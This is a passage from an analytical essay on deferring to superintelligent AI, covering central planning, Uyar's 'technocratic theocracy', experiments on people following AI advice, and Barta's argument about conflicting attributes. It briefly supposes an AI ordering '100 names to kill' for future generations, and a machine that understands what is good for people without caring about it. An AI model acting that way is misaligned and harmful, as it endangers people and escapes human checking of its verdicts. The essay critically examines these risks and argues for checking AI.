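How useful an approximation is depends on the problem. A route 2% longer than the shortest one uses about 2% more petrol. But a machine that knows 999 of the 1,000 relevant facts about a patient could still seriously harm her by recommending penicillin, if the missing fact is that she is allergic to it.

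A well-informed and impartial adviser could still often judge what is good for you better than you can, as a good doctor sometimes does. But its opinion wouldn't settle the question, because it might not know the fact that matters most. It would also have to care about what is good for you, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that understanding this doesn't imply caring about it.

### Planning an economy

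Hayek, whom Andreessen cites in his manifesto, gave the classic argument against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He said that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows about a half-empty steamer, and an estate agent knows which flat is about to fall vacant. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before a planning office could collect it. Prices convey the part of this knowledge that other people need. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economize without having to know why.

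People have long hoped that computers would make central planning work. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had defended socialist planning in the 1930s, wrote in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted that large amounts of data would give planning a bigger role over the next thirty years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI could favour centralization by turning local knowledge into data and processing far more of it.

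Lange's answer is about doing the sums, so it misses Hayek's main point, which was about getting the facts. Ma, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do address that point. Payments, phones and sensors now record much that only the shipper or the estate agent used to know, and supermarket chains already plan deliveries to thousands of shops centrally. AI will probably make central planning work for more decisions than it does today.

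A superintelligent planner would still lack some facts. A factory manager has a reason to understate her factory's capacity if she expects her targets to rise with it. Nobody knows what people would pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, often not even its future buyers. The planner could run trials to find out, but then it would be learning by trial and error, as firms do. Amodei lists things that limit even a very intelligent machine, such as missing data and the slowness of the outside world, and these apply to planning as much as to biology.

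To plan without error, a machine would have to foresee every harvest, invention and change of taste, which takes something like the knowledge of Laplace's intellect. Even with that knowledge, a planner choosing between a hospital in the north and a railway in the south would have to judge whose gain matters more.

#### When the public can predict the planner

The people affected by the plan may also have AI. Suppose the planner foresees a copper shortage in spring and intends to ration it from March. If manufacturers use their own systems to predict the rationing, they will stock up in January and the shortage will come early. The planner can try to allow for this, and the manufacturers can try to predict the planner's adjustment, but by Wolpert's theorem they can't both be guaranteed to be right.

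A firm can hide goods from a planner that predicts well, even if the firm itself predicts badly. If the firm tosses a coin to choose which of two warehouses will hold its copper, and the planner can search only one, the planner will find the copper half the time, however intelligent it is. To search both, it would need more inspectors.

A government could protect its plan by forbidding citizens to use good forecasting systems. The plan would then work partly because citizens knew less than they could have, and they might reasonably object to that even if the plan kept the shops full.

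### Uyar's technocratic theocracy

In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) warns that people may stop questioning a superintelligence. He compares the traditional attributes of God with what a machine might have, matching omniscience with access to vast amounts of data. He grants that no machine could have unlimited power and that nothing is infallible, but he predicts that people will see the machine as all-knowing whether or not it is.

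He expects this to happen gradually. The machine ends a famine or a pandemic, so people trust it more and give it more authority. Politicians gladly let it make the painful decisions, and after a while nobody is used to making them. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy", which can arise without anyone joining an AI church. The machine gives verdicts without reasons that anyone can follow, like a god who sends a holy book, and technical experts stand between it and the public.

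Uyar's test case is a machine that has prevented a dozen wars and then announces "100 names to kill tomorrow for the greater good of future generations". He fears that officials would say it must know something they don't. It might, but its record shows only that it is good at preventing wars. It has no record of judging when killing people would help distant generations, and no one alive could check the result.

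Uyar also says that nobody double-checks a one-dollar calculator. Most users don't, but they can rely on it because other people do check. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes got divisions wrong, after its answers differed from those of his other computers.

### How far people defer to AI

Experiments give Uyar's prediction some support, though the deference they find is patchier and less reverent than he describes.

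People tend to assume that a more intelligent machine will be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) studied 331 British participants, telling some that AI would probably surpass the cleverest humans and others that it would never match them. The first group expected AI to be more moral, by 0.48 standard deviations. In a second pilot study, with 374 people and an invented system called OmegaAI, the difference was 0.63. But in both studies, even people who read about the cleverer AI rated it less moral than an average human. In the first study they also thought it more dangerous, which suggests they did not regard it as an infallible guide.

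People can follow advice from a source they don't much trust. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports an experiment in which 189 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle your laptop for $200 when a stranger offers $300. They read advice that ChatGPT had written, but some of them thought it came from a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how far they followed the advice.

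In a second experiment, 490 people first asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless answers, and it advised one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. It then gave everyone normal advice about a dilemma. Participants' answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen the absurd advice moved about as far as the rest. Some of that movement probably reflects the ordinary variation when people set a slider twice. In a third experiment, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations without reasons, though absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer on its own and accept it if it seems good enough.

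This is nearly the opposite of Uyar's story, in which a long record of success builds trust. It isn't reassuring, though, because people who ignore a machine's record will also ignore its failures.

A friendlier manner can increase deference without improving decisions. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, an AI always recommended the answer that the participant had not chosen. People who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one in 24.2% of trials with a neutral AI and 32.3% with one that seemed more socially intelligent. People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 26.3% and 39.4% of trials, respectively. More people started with the right answer, so the extra switching did about as much harm as good.

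People say they are more independent than this. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice for military decisions, none of the participants with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These reports may be accurate, but the people who rated the philosopher above ChatGPT still followed both equally. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it fitted what they already believed, and a public that behaved this way would obey a superintelligence selectively.

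#### Does thinking about God make a difference?

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported that thinking about God made people more accepting of AI, based on eight experiments with 2,462 participants. In one experiment, some people wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dentist's waiting room heard religious or secular music. Data on the use of automated investment advice by 53,563 people in 21 countries pointed in the same direction. The proposed explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advice less appealing. This has little to do with AI seeming divine, and the experiments didn't support the alternative that God and AI seem mysterious in the same way. Cutright says in Fuqua School of Business' *Research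 Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* that the preference for human advice shrank towards 50/50 but didn't reverse.

The result hasn't held up well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, but not the other three, and found no effect distinguishable from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. Even at 0.03, thinking about God would explain less than a tenth of 1% of the variation in people's answers. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the effect depends on how well participants carry out the task and on what they thought of AI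 beforehand. That could be true, but it would take a new experiment to show it. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan, with 168 and 120 participants, which found that thinking about God does make people feel smaller. This supports the first step of the explanation but not the step from feeling small to preferring AI.

Religious people seem to ask AI for moral advice more often. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. How often people asked a chatbot for moral advice correlated with how often they prayed and attended services (0.31 in one study and 0.33 in the other) and with how religious they said they were (0.21 and 0.27). Most of the link seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice, since religious people also consulted other, non-religious sources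 more. Seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for a smaller part. A general tendency to defer to authority made no reliable difference once Zheng and colleagues controlled for the other factors. Surveys like these can't show causation, and people who ask for advice may not obey it.

### Better than us is not always right

Whether people will obey a superintelligence is one question, and whether they should is another. Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 decisions it will make about 10 mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it makes none is

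0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

A system would have to be wrong less than once in about 1,440 decisions to have an even chance of making 1,000 decisions without a mistake.

Mistakes often aren't independent. If one system with a 1% error rate answers the same question for 1,000 hospitals, there is a 99% chance that it makes no mistakes and a 1% chance that it makes 1,000. The average is 10, the same as if the mistakes were independent, but a health service could recover from 10 scattered errors much more easily than from the same error everywhere at once.

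You should still usually take the advice. Suppose you are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right 99% of the time, and your mistakes have nothing to do with the adviser's. In 1,000 decisions you will disagree about 108 times. The adviser will be right in 99 of those cases and you in 9, so the odds are 11 to 1 in its favour. If you have to choose on the spot, you should overrule it only when wrongly obeying would be more than 11 times as bad as wrongly refusing.

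But you often don't have to choose on the spot. Those 108 disagreements include 9 of the adviser's 10 mistakes. If you can investigate them and find out who was right, only one mistake gets through, whereas all 10 would if you always obeyed the adviser. So a checker who is wrong ten times as often as the adviser can still remove nine tenths of its errors.

This supports one of Uyar's remedies, preventing any one company from owning the technology. Rival systems could check one another's verdicts, although systems trained on the same data may share the same mistakes. Uyar's other remedies are teaching critical thinking and making AI systems transparent, and he doubts that all three together would be enough.

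### Barta's argument that the attributes conflict

The most hopeful picture combines all three of the best-known divine attributes, in a machine that is all-knowing, all-powerful and good. Philosophers have long asked how a God with all three could allow so much suffering. Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, argues that a machine would face a similar conflict even if the attributes were weaker. He replaces "all-knowing" with "as knowledgeable as physics allows", and treats power and goodness in the same way. In outline, he argues:

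1. A godlike superintelligence would be as knowledgeable, as capable and as well aligned with good values as possible.
2. A machine can gain some knowledge or capability only by becoming less well aligned.
3. So a machine with the most knowledge and capability possible would not be as well aligned as possible.
4. So a godlike superintelligence can't exist.

The conclusion follows if the second step is true. Barta gives four ways it might be. Studying ever smaller particles might take so much energy that the experiment destroys the experimenter. A machine might discover that nothing is really right or wrong and stop caring about people. It might also decide that morality is only for the weak, or that kindness is inefficient. He says that nobody can strictly disprove any of these and that only one has to be true. That doesn't make the step likely, though. If each had an independent 1% chance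 of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be under 4%.

A better and more ordinary example is the lethal dose of a new poison. The quickest way to find the exact dose for humans is to test the poison on people. A good machine would refuse to do this, and so might never learn the dose. A machine that has to learn faces this choice, unlike a God who knows things without experiments, so the second step is probably true of machines.

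The conclusion is less alarming than it sounds. Let k be a machine's knowledge and g its goodness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that physics allows only combinations where

k^n + g^n ≤ 1.

No machine can score 1 on both, whatever n is, but a machine can score 0.71 on both if n is 2, 0.93 if n is 10, and 0.99 if n is 100. Barta's argument shows at most that there is some trade-off, and it puts no limit on n. Similarly, no car can be both the fastest possible and the safest possible, yet today's cars are both faster and safer than those of a century ago.

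Barta ends by doubting that a superintelligence can be aligned at all, and wants "airtight proof" that it can before anyone tries to build one. But his premises are about a machine that is as good as possible, and people could live safely with one that was good enough. His argument therefore doesn't provide a strong reason to demand proof of safety first, though there may be others.

| Conclusion | Knowledge it needs | Verdict |
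|---|---|---|
| It would often see what is good for you better than you do | Relative advantage | Plausible, but it would also have to care |
| Its view of what is good for you would settle the matter | Every non-moral fact, on Firth's definition | Out of reach, and ideal observers might disagree |
| It could plan some things better than people do | Relative advantage, plus good data | Plausible, and already true of some deliveries |
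| It could run an economy without error | Every local fact and everyone's future choices | Out of reach, especially if the public can predict the planner |
| People will treat it as infallible | None, since belief is enough | Possible, but experiments find patchy deference and little reverence |
| People should always obey it | The right answer to every question it decides | Doesn't follow from its being smarter, and checking it helps |
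| It would be as knowledgeable, capable and good as possible | The most that physics allows | Probably impossible, but it could still be very good and very capable |
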